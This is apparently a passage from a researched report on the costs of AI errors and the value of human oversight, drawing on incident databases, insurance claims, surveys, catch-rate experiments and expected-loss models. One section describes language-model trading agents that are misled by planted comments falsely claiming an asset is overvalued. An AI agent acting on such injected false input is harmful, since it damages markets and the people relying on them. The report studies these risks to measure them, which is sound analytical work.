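Eling finds that in incident data from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the rate of physical harm is more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. The rate appears to be a share of recorded incidents rather than of decisions, and a check that works usually leaves no incident to record, so the finding does not show that supervision halves the harm.

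Suppose an unsupervised system makes 1,000 errors, 100 of which would injure somebody, and all of them enter the database. The rate of physical harm is 10%. If reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous errors and 75% of the others, the database contains 10 dangerous errors and 225 others, a rate of 4.3%. The rate falls by a little more than half but the number of injuries falls by 90%, so comparing the rates understates the benefit of supervision. Comparing rates across different kinds of systems could also exaggerate the benefit. A self-driving car can injure people and a program that drafts letters generally can't, so their rates would differ even if supervision had no effect.

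Most records lack even this much detail about oversight. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigns each incident a single main failure, the one nearest to the harm. This method can leave out an absent reviewer, who is often a less direct cause than the system's own error. Mandatory reports may eventually give more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, and that a draft of the accompanying code of practice commits its signatories to describe the chain of events and the root cause. An investigator could learn from such a report whether anyone had a chance to intervene, but only serious incidents must be reported.

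### Insurance claims

Insurers have a stronger reason than volunteers to get the amounts right, because they pay the claims. Allianz reports AI-related claims worth millions of euros. *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, a German version of Allianz's announcement, specifies that this is a reserve value, meaning money an insurer sets aside for claims it may have to pay. The examples are vehicle accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems, and lawsuits by shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100m in total. This figure is a projection from known cases, not a total of all AI losses.

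Allianz divides AI losses into four categories, which IT-Online sets out. They overlap only partly with the harms that a human check could prevent.

| Category | What it covers | Connection with a missing human check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | An incorrect action, decision or output by the AI system is the main cause | Close to the single errors that escape when nobody reviews them |
| AI-related loss | AI is a material factor, but the loss arises from wider business, legal or governance problems | Often none, as when a company overstates what its AI can do |
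| AI-accelerated loss | AI helps criminals to attack or defraud | Depends on the victim's checks |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else starts the failure, and reliance on AI with poor fallbacks makes it longer or more expensive | Close to the cost of slow recovery |

The vehicle accidents are presumably direct losses. The shareholder lawsuits are AI-related losses, and most of them could have arisen even if a person had reviewed every AI decision. American shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 by August. Allianz does not divide the $100m between the categories, so an analyst can't remove the part unrelated to oversight.

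The $100m also excludes losses that insurers record under other categories. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, AI probably played a role in many cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures, but nobody can prove it. Insurers record these losses as cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability claims. Allianz estimates that AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, although it came second in the company's 2026 ranking of business risks.

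Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call exposure of this kind "silent AI", meaning that an insurer might have to pay for an AI-related loss under a policy written without AI in mind. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent and that insurers have largely failed to price it. The company sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as exaggerated and self-serving. Exposure is what insurers might have to pay, not what they have paid, so multiplying the $100m by ten would not give the true loss even if the estimate is right.

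Insurance itself passes costs to outsiders when premiums don't reflect the risk from weaker oversight. If a firm dismisses its reviewers and its premium stays the same, the insurer takes on part of the added expected loss and eventually passes it to other policyholders through their premiums.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the research institute RAND, compares AI incidents with US lawsuits, state laws and the policy documents that insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation is the most common problem in the incidents, while the lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Lawsuits are a poor sample of the harm because people misled by a false answer probably seldom sue, whereas publishers and film studios have lawyers and a large sum at stake. Disputes over the books and pictures used to train a model also have little to do with whether anyone reviews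 its output.

RAND also identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across insurance lines, with one cause producing many claims at once. For example, a faulty update to a widely used model might lead to negligence claims from clients, shareholder lawsuits and business interruption claims. An insurer that tracks each line separately could mistake these for unrelated losses.

### The EY survey

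In 2025 the consulting firm EY ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI, at organisations with annual revenue above $1bn in 21 countries. EY (2025) reports that 99% of the organisations had lost money through AI-related risks and that 64% had lost more than $1m. The average loss among those affected was $4.4m, which EY calls a conservative estimate. For an organisation of this size, $4.4m is less than 0.5% of annual revenue.

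If the survey answers are accurate, 624 companies each lost more than $1m, so the sample alone lost more than $624m. That is over six times the $100m that Allianz expects the known cases to cost insurers. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* estimates the sample's total losses at $4.3bn, which is 43 times the Allianz figure.

Part of the gap comes from EY's broad definition of an AI-related risk. The most common risks were breaches of AI regulations (57% of organisations), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that 52% of British respondents named high energy use that affected sustainability goals. A company can't normally claim on its insurance for a missed energy target, and a reviewer of AI decisions wouldn't have prevented it. Since 99% of companies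 reported a loss, the survey probably counted almost any cost that an executive associates with AI.

The executives may also have guessed. Only 12% of them could match the right controls to five AI risks, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. This casts some doubt on their loss estimates, although someone can know what a failure cost without knowing how to prevent it. EY advises companies on AI governance and so benefits when the losses look large. The period is also unclear, because Infosecurity Magazine describes the British losses as those of the past year, while EY's announcement gives no period.

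Even if the survey answers are accurate, the losses companies report could far exceed the claims insurers pay, because insurers cover only part of a loss. Large companies usually accept a retention, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself. Suppose that each of the 624 companies lost $1.5m and had a retention of $1m per incident. If each loss came from a single incident, insurers would pay $312m of the $936m total. If each company instead had ten incidents of $150,000, insurers would pay nothing. Claims also take time to arrive, and Allianz expects many more as adoption spreads. The survey and the claims could therefore both be correct, and neither can be used to check the other.

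EY also found that companies that had lost more than $10m had an average of 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, against 6.4 for those that had lost $1m or less. Controls may well prevent losses, but this comparison does not establish this, because companies that use AI more heavily have more to lose. The survey also does not separate human checks from other controls. Better monitoring could hide the benefit of controls, since a company that looks for losses will find more of them.

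### Harm that reaches no record

EY asked companies about their own losses. If an AI system wrongly refuses a customer a loan and she never complains, the company has little or no loss to report. The survey counts harm to outsiders only when it leads to compensation, a fine or lost business for the company. Its design therefore leaves out most of the external cost. Even if the $4.3bn total overstates the companies' own losses, it could still be too low as an estimate of total harm, including harm to outsiders.

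Liability claims do record harm to outsiders, but only to those who claim. As Kolt points out, each victim may lose too little to make a claim worthwhile. In the Robodebt case, only about 29% of the people with false debts registered for the latest settlement, even after a royal commission and a class action. If non-claimants had suffered as much on average as claimants, an analyst would have to multiply the claimants' losses by about 3.5 to estimate the total. For an error that no lawyer has noticed, the proportion who claim is presumably much lower. Slow harms may never produce a claim. *Safe by Benchmark* gives the examples of dependency and subtle persuasion, which seldom lead to a single event that anyone could report.

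Company filings add little evidence on external costs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The study did not observe what the incidents cost, so when a filing left out the risk behind an incident, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. An investor would worry about an undisclosed cost, but an incident that cost the company nothing may matter more for estimating external costs, because any harm it did fell on others.

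Alfi and Cone (2026) conclude in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks it consistently. Their firm, Oxford Economics, found that companies describe AI risks in generic terms, with little information about how often incidents happen or how bad they are. Public repositories rely on crowdsourcing and apply uneven standards. Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech drafted a template for American financial companies to record each incident's type, cause, direct and indirect financial effects, and details such as the kind of AI involved. Practitioners have not yet tested it. Such records could support an estimate of the external cost only if they showed who bore each loss and whether a person could have stopped it.

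### What insurers' exclusions reveal

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures other people or damages their property or reputation, so the exclusions affect payments to people outside the business. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

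The number averages only 48 per state, and one insurer may file the same wording in many states. Insurers may also file an exclusion without using it. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that Verisk's exclusion is optional. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* reports that AIG, one of the large insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions.

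An insurer that excludes a risk doesn't necessarily expect large average losses from it. Suppose one group of policies produces 1,000 independent claims of $1,000 each a year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of producing $1bn of claims at once. Both have an expected loss of $1m a year. An insurer can cover the first group out of premiums, but to cover the second it must have $1bn available, so it might reasonably exclude only the second. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar distinction. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but can't price an error in a shared model that produces thousands of claims together.

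Insurers can also exclude AI because they know too little about the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a finding by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and strains five more. Leung and colleagues use a shorter list of tests, including whether insurers can assess the probability of a loss, whether losses are independent of each other, and whether the largest possible loss has a limit. A risk can fail all of these tests even if its average loss is modest. Insurers also have a commercial motive for the exclusions, because they are trying to sell separate AI policies alongside them, as Jones Day observes.

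An insurance premium would be more informative than an exclusion, which gives no figure for expected losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50m. The premium for such a policy would put a rough ceiling on the insurer's own estimate of its expected payout. If the premium were $1m a year, for example, the insurer would presumably expect to pay out less than that on average.

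Exclusions can also change the external cost itself. The firm in the earlier example owes outsiders $150m but has only $50m. If its insurer covers the other $100m, the victims are paid in full. If the policy excludes the loss, they are left $100m short, even though the AI system made the same error. The exclusion gives the firm more reason to keep its reviewers, because it must pay the first $50m itself, but losses above $50m give it no further reason to be careful.

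## Experiments on how often people catch errors and how often models err together

Accident reports and insurance claims seldom show what share of errors people catch, but researchers can measure this catch rate by planting errors. If they put ten mistakes into a document and a reviewer finds four, the catch rate is 40%. Other studies have measured how much skill people lose when a machine shares their work, and how often different AI systems make the same mistake.

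### Catch rates without AI advice

People are good at finding simple errors. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

Faulty reasoning is much harder to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials with peer reviewers of scientific papers. In one, the ten major errors mostly escaped the 203 participants, who caught roughly one in three. The conclusions did not follow from the results, but 68% of the participants missed this. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors (29%), and a short training course improved this only modestly. These reviewers had no AI system to rely on, so a low catch rate does not necessarily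 mean that AI has made people careless.

Human review can also work well on machine output. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to find than wrong words, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### Catch rates when the AI system is wrong

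Wrong advice can make a reviewer less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so each group's unaided rate probably lies between its two figures.

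A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 found a smaller effect with a real chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points.

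If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was twice as large, and the physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of them, or 54% using the adjusted gap. The catch rate among physicians who read the wrong advice was probably lower, since only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, as NEJM Clinician notes. All participants had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. The trial had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether the chatbot did more good than harm.

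Warnings can recover part of the loss. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal can help only if the three models do not make the same mistake as the chatbot.

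Reviewers can also notice an error without stopping it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, which is somewhat reassuring if larger errors also do more harm. But experts often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, so 44% may overstate the catch rate.

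Whether people catch errors in computer code depends on whether the failure is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, or had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

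An automatic test would have stopped the visible failures anyway, so human review mainly adds protection against silent defects, which people are bad at catching. A loss estimate that uses an average catch rate over both kinds of defect will therefore exaggerate what the reviewer contributes.

A reviewer's confidence is also not a reliable guide to the share of errors they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

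### Document review with AI assistance

AI can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded and the creditor asked the court to rule without a hearing. Sixty-six law students checked whether these requests met the legal requirements. Those with an AI assistant, which cited the relevant passages, were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without. On requirements that took a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. Accuracy here includes correctly passing sound paperwork, so it is not a catch rate. The students were also checking creditors' filings rather than an AI system's decisions.

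The same researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller one, and 32% needed correction before judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify over a dozen requirements in about 55 pages. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests a year, so a 4% rate would mean up to 1,200 judgments that it should have refused. The harm falls on defendants, only 6% of whom respond to debt cases in this court.

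These errors got past a human check, and calculating a catch rate would also require the number of errors the attorneys caught. The researchers drew about half their sample from requests rather than granted judgments, and the court eventually granted all of those requests too. This suggests that outright refusals are rare, although the attorneys may have sent some requests back for correction first.

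### From catch rates to losses

The hypothetical firm's AI system makes 1,000 errors a year. If the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%, the number they miss rises from 200 to 400, and the harm doubles. If the catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, the number missed rises from 600 to 800, and the harm increases by only a third.

The table applies some of the measured catch rates to the same firm, where each error does $5,000 of harm, 70% of it to outsiders. The last column is the harm reviewers prevent, minus their $2m cost.

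| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Errors that escape | Harm to outsiders | Society's gain from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists, planted slips | 89.3% | 107 | $0.37m | $2.5m |
| Original assumption | 80% | 200 | $0.70m | $2.0m |
| Lower assumption | 60% | 400 | $1.40m | $1.0m |
| Experts reviewing AI ratings | 44% | 560 | $1.96m | $0.2m |
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong AI advice | 19.8% | 802 | $2.81m | −$1.0m |

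Whether the reviewers are worth having depends on which study's catch rate is used. A lower catch rate also has opposite effects on two quantities that are easy to confuse. When the rate falls from 80% to 60%, the harm that outsiders suffer with the check in place rises from $0.7m to $1.4m, but the external cost of removing the check falls from $2.8m to $2.1m, because the check prevents less harm.

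The effect is smaller when the human check is only one stage of several. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for American food benefits in which AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of the genuine flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If reviewers correct only 60% of the genuine flags, the share they leave uncorrected doubles from 20% to 40%, but the share of all detectable errors left uncorrected rises only from 36% to 52%. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions then reach their target for payment errors when staff review only flagged cases, compared with 21 if reviewers correct every genuine flag. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises these numbers to 24 and 27.

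### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured today may not last, because people who work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, which Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. According to The Hospitalist, four centres introduced AI tools for finding polyps at the end of 2021, and from then on randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI.

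The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, some before the change and some after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which endoscopists find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The Decoder reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The detection rate covers all patients, including those with no adenoma to find, so it is lower than the catch rate, which covers only patients who have one. If the share of patients with an adenoma stayed the same, the catch rate fell by 21%, whatever that share was, but the increase in misses depends on the share. If 40% of patients had an adenoma, the doctors failed to find any in 29% of those patients before the change and in 44% afterwards. If half of patients had one, the figures are 43% and 55%.

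The study was observational. Random assignment after 2021 kept doctors from choosing easy patients for the examinations without AI, but nothing ensured that the earlier patients were comparable with the later ones. Workload or routines may also have changed. ICT&Health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that the data run from September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used AI for only about three months by the end. That is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive, which might be easier to reverse. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

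The fall was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. The larger fall could also be partly a return to normal, since a centre whose first few months are unusually good will tend to do worse later.

The study drew responses in the same journal. A commentary quoted in Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also discussed deskilling in a letter that December, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Other experts called for more rigorous studies and for regular practice without AI.

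Even if AI caused the whole fall, the centres could still detect more adenomas overall, because earlier research found that AI raises detection while it is in use. If a tenth of examinations took place without AI, a loss of 6 percentage points on those would cancel out a gain of about 0.7 points on the rest. Any larger gain would leave patients better off on average, though one can infer little from this average about the skills needed in an emergency.

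### How often models give the same wrong answer

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so firms that use different systems may still err together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a public ranking with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger ranking from Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

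Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A more worrying result is that more accurate models agreed more often. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies have a predicted agreement of 60%. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Some of the agreement between accurate models may not come from shared mistakes, however, because if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that the test marks as an error.

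A loss estimate needs the rate at which both models fail together, which the agreement rate does not measure. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If their failures are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of all questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they give the same wrong answer on 6%.

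The result is relevant to whether AI systems can replace human checkers because it measures part of the overlap in blind spots that Catalini and colleagues did not measure. A checking model could answer each question itself and approve any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half of the first model's errors, and the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, it will approve 30% of those errors. It would approve 17% if it picked its wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found this bias when they used one model to grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

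They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had unrelated random preferences, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these exclusions are errors, since sensible firms would all turn down an applicant who suited none of them. No firm would see from its own records that an applicant had been rejected everywhere, and the harm falls on the excluded applicants.

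### Correlated behaviour in a simulated market

Agreement is harder to interpret when models act instead of answering questions, because they may agree for a good reason. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, two competent traders will both buy it, and their buying moves the price towards $120. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the behaviour that had this kind of justification before looking for correlation in the rest.

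The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between value and price, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they fitted a straight line predicting its trade from the gap. They treated the part of the model's behaviour that the line explains as corrective and the rest as the remainder. They then measured how closely the remainders moved together across the scenarios for each of the 21 pairs of models.

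Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by users' votes or by an exam-style benchmark. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by votes and 58% when it was measured by the benchmark, but a shared provider had no significant effect. The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect all six. The remainder also includes any reasonable response to analysts' views and any nonlinear response to the price gap, so it is not necessarily a mistake.

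Correlation limits how far errors cancel out in a crowd. For agents with equally variable remainders, the formula is

*variance of the average = (1 − correlation) × variance ÷ number of agents + correlation × variance*

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were used, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore have about the same variance as two independent ones. The regression shows only that more capable models have more correlated remainders. Their minimum variance is not necessarily higher, because their remainders may also be smaller.

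The researchers then tested three of the models, one at a time, in a simulated market for a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, left the largest remaining pricing error because it traded most cautiously.

The benefit disappeared when every agent received the same false information. In each round, the agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

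The experiment shows how much damage a shared false input can do, but it does not test whether more capable models make a market riskier. The researchers did not vary correlation separately from the other differences between models, or mix several models in one market. The market also had no human reviewers, who might have approved the same trades if they had read the same eight comments.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

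Participants in an experiment may take less care than they would at work, because their mistakes harm no one, or more care, because they know they are being studied. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small test of AI-drafted discharge notes for emergency patients, in which five of six physicians removed the one invented detail and the least experienced left it in.

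Reviewers with ordinary workloads have less time for this kind of checking. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took 14.1 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes from real clinics unchanged. Some of those notes were no doubt correct, so this figure doesn't measure missed errors. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so a single catch rate for a whole organisation may hide large differences between reviewers.

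Errors are also far more common in experiments than in the hypothetical firm's system. They appeared in half of the Pakistani trial's cases and 30% of the later mammograms, but the firm's system is wrong in only 0.1% of decisions. If the firm's reviewers behaved like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would flag 440 of the 1,000 errors and 99,900 correct decisions, so only about one flag in 230 would mark a real error. The reviewers would probably become more reluctant to object and so catch a smaller share of errors.

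Reviewers might be right to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written financial briefs by looking up figures. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The study counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as a loss of 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. At an error rate of 0.1%, a full check would take 27 minutes to save an expected 36 seconds. If the reviewer's employer bore only 30% of the 10-hour loss, a full check would be worthwhile for the employer only above an error rate of 15%. People may not respond to these incentives as an AI reviewer does, but the same calculation applies to their employers.

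The models also change. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and the most capable model in the simulated market was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier version of the reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*. A better model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice than those researchers plant. The measured correlations may also be out of date. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, newer and more accurate models will agree on wrong answers more than 60% of the time, but nobody can calculate the new figure from the old regression.

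## Models of expected loss when automated errors are correlated

Models of expected loss estimate the harm from AI errors in money. They combine an error rate and a cost per error with experimental results, which include the share of errors caught and some measures of how often AI systems err together. A model of one firm is enough for single errors, but failures shared across firms require a model of many firms. In such a model, correlation can make the worst years far worse without changing the average loss.

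### A model of one firm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as a product of three terms:

*expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × average severity*

P(failure) is the probability that the system gets the decision wrong, which depends on how well its developers built and tested it. The middle term is the probability that a failure causes harm. It rises with the level of automation, which Srivastava and Sah score from 0 to 1. The score is the highest of three ratings: how much authority the system has, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. A system that needs approval for every action can therefore score close to 1 if nobody would notice a failure for days. Average severity is the average loss when harm occurs.

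The product is exact if harm comes only from failures that take effect and the level of automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah also assume that every failure that takes effect does harm, so the middle term is the probability that a failure takes effect, which is one minus the catch rate. Their formula is therefore the accounting identity for single errors without the external share.

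In an invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong. Each error that takes effect costs $50,000. If 85% of the errors take effect, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. If people review the larger approvals and only 15% of the errors take effect, the expected loss falls to $225 per application. The review reduces the expected loss by $1.05m a month and costs $100,000.

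Review does well here mainly because the stakes are high. Each application carries a potential loss of $1,500 (3% of $50,000), compared with $5 per decision at the hypothetical firm in the earlier sections. The lender's review costs $100 per application, so it pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by about 7 percentage points. Even the mediocre reviewers in the experiments could probably achieve that.

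However, the $50,000 in the example covers only the lender's own losses, which are regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. It includes no external costs, such as the loss to an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses and who may lose a house as a result. To estimate the harm to society, an analyst would have to add the applicants' losses and subtract the fines, which are transfers to the state.

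The assumptions may also fail. A firm that automates heavily might test its systems more carefully because nobody will be watching them, or less carefully because it trusts them. Severity may also depend on automation, since a failure that nobody stops goes on doing damage. Srivastava and Sah leave both questions to later work. They estimate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to reliably detect a threefold difference in harm. It would also need the number of deployments that the incidents came from, which existing databases lack.

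### What one loss says about probability

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital's runaway order router, using the commonly reported loss of $440m. They set the automation level at 0.9 and the firm's maximum exposure at $500m, and solve $440m = P(failure) × 0.9 × $500m. This gives a failure probability of about 98% each time Knight installed software.

This result can't be right, because it implies that Knight had a disaster almost every time it updated a program. The calculation uses one actual loss as the expected loss. The expected loss is an average over all of Knight's installations, most of which presumably went well. Similarly, a fire that does $440,000 of damage to a $500,000 house does not mean the house had an 88% chance of burning down. The damage is evidence of how severe a fire can be, but estimating the probability of a fire requires counting the houses that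 did not burn.

Suppose instead that one such installation in 1,000 failed. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.9 × $500m, or $450,000 per installation. That is about a thousandth of the figure that Srivastava and Sah use. (Two of those other inputs are doubtful as well. The 0.9 is a score for automation, not a probability of harm, and a maximum exposure is not an average severity.)

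The error carries over into their comparison of remedies. They calculate that better oversight, which they assume would cut the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, would have reduced the expected loss to $74m. Better testing, which would cut the failure probability from 98% to 10%, would by their calculation have reduced it to $45m. The proportional saving from oversight, 83%, depends on the assumed 0.15 but not on the failure probability. The saving from testing does depend on the failure probability, so a target of 10% would be no improvement if only one installation in 1,000 failed to begin with.

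The dollar value of oversight changes most. With the 98% figure, oversight saves $368m per installation, so an annual cost of $1m to $5m looks trivial. With one failure in 1,000, it saves $375,000 per installation, and Knight would have had to make between three and 14 such installations a year to justify the same cost, which it may well have done.

The oversight scenario also includes a switch that halts trading after five minutes. If Knight lost money at a steady rate, the switch would have limited the loss to about $49m, though it would not have prevented it. This benefit belongs in the severity term, which the model treats as fixed.

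### Many firms with a common factor

The expected total loss for a group of firms is the sum of their individual expected losses, whether or not the firms fail together. If each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of ten fail per year. That average can be the same whether about ten fail every year or several hundred fail once in a generation.

Banks have the same problem with loans, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) derived a formula for the share of a large loan portfolio that defaults. In his model, a borrower defaults if its assets end up worth less than its debts, and changes in the value of every borrower's assets depend partly on a common factor such as the state of the economy.

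An analyst can use the same structure for firms that rely on AI. Each firm gets a score for the year:

*score = √r × common factor + √(1 − r) × own factor*

The common factor might represent the quality of an AI model that all the firms use, and each firm's own factor might represent its data, staff and luck. All the factors follow a standard bell curve and are independent of one another. The correlation between any two firms' scores is then r. A firm fails if its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst chooses so that each firm fails with probability p.

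Once the common factor has taken its value for the year, the remaining differences between firms are independent and nearly cancel out in a large group. If the common factor is s standard deviations worse than average, then

*share failing = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + s√r) ÷ √(1 − r))*

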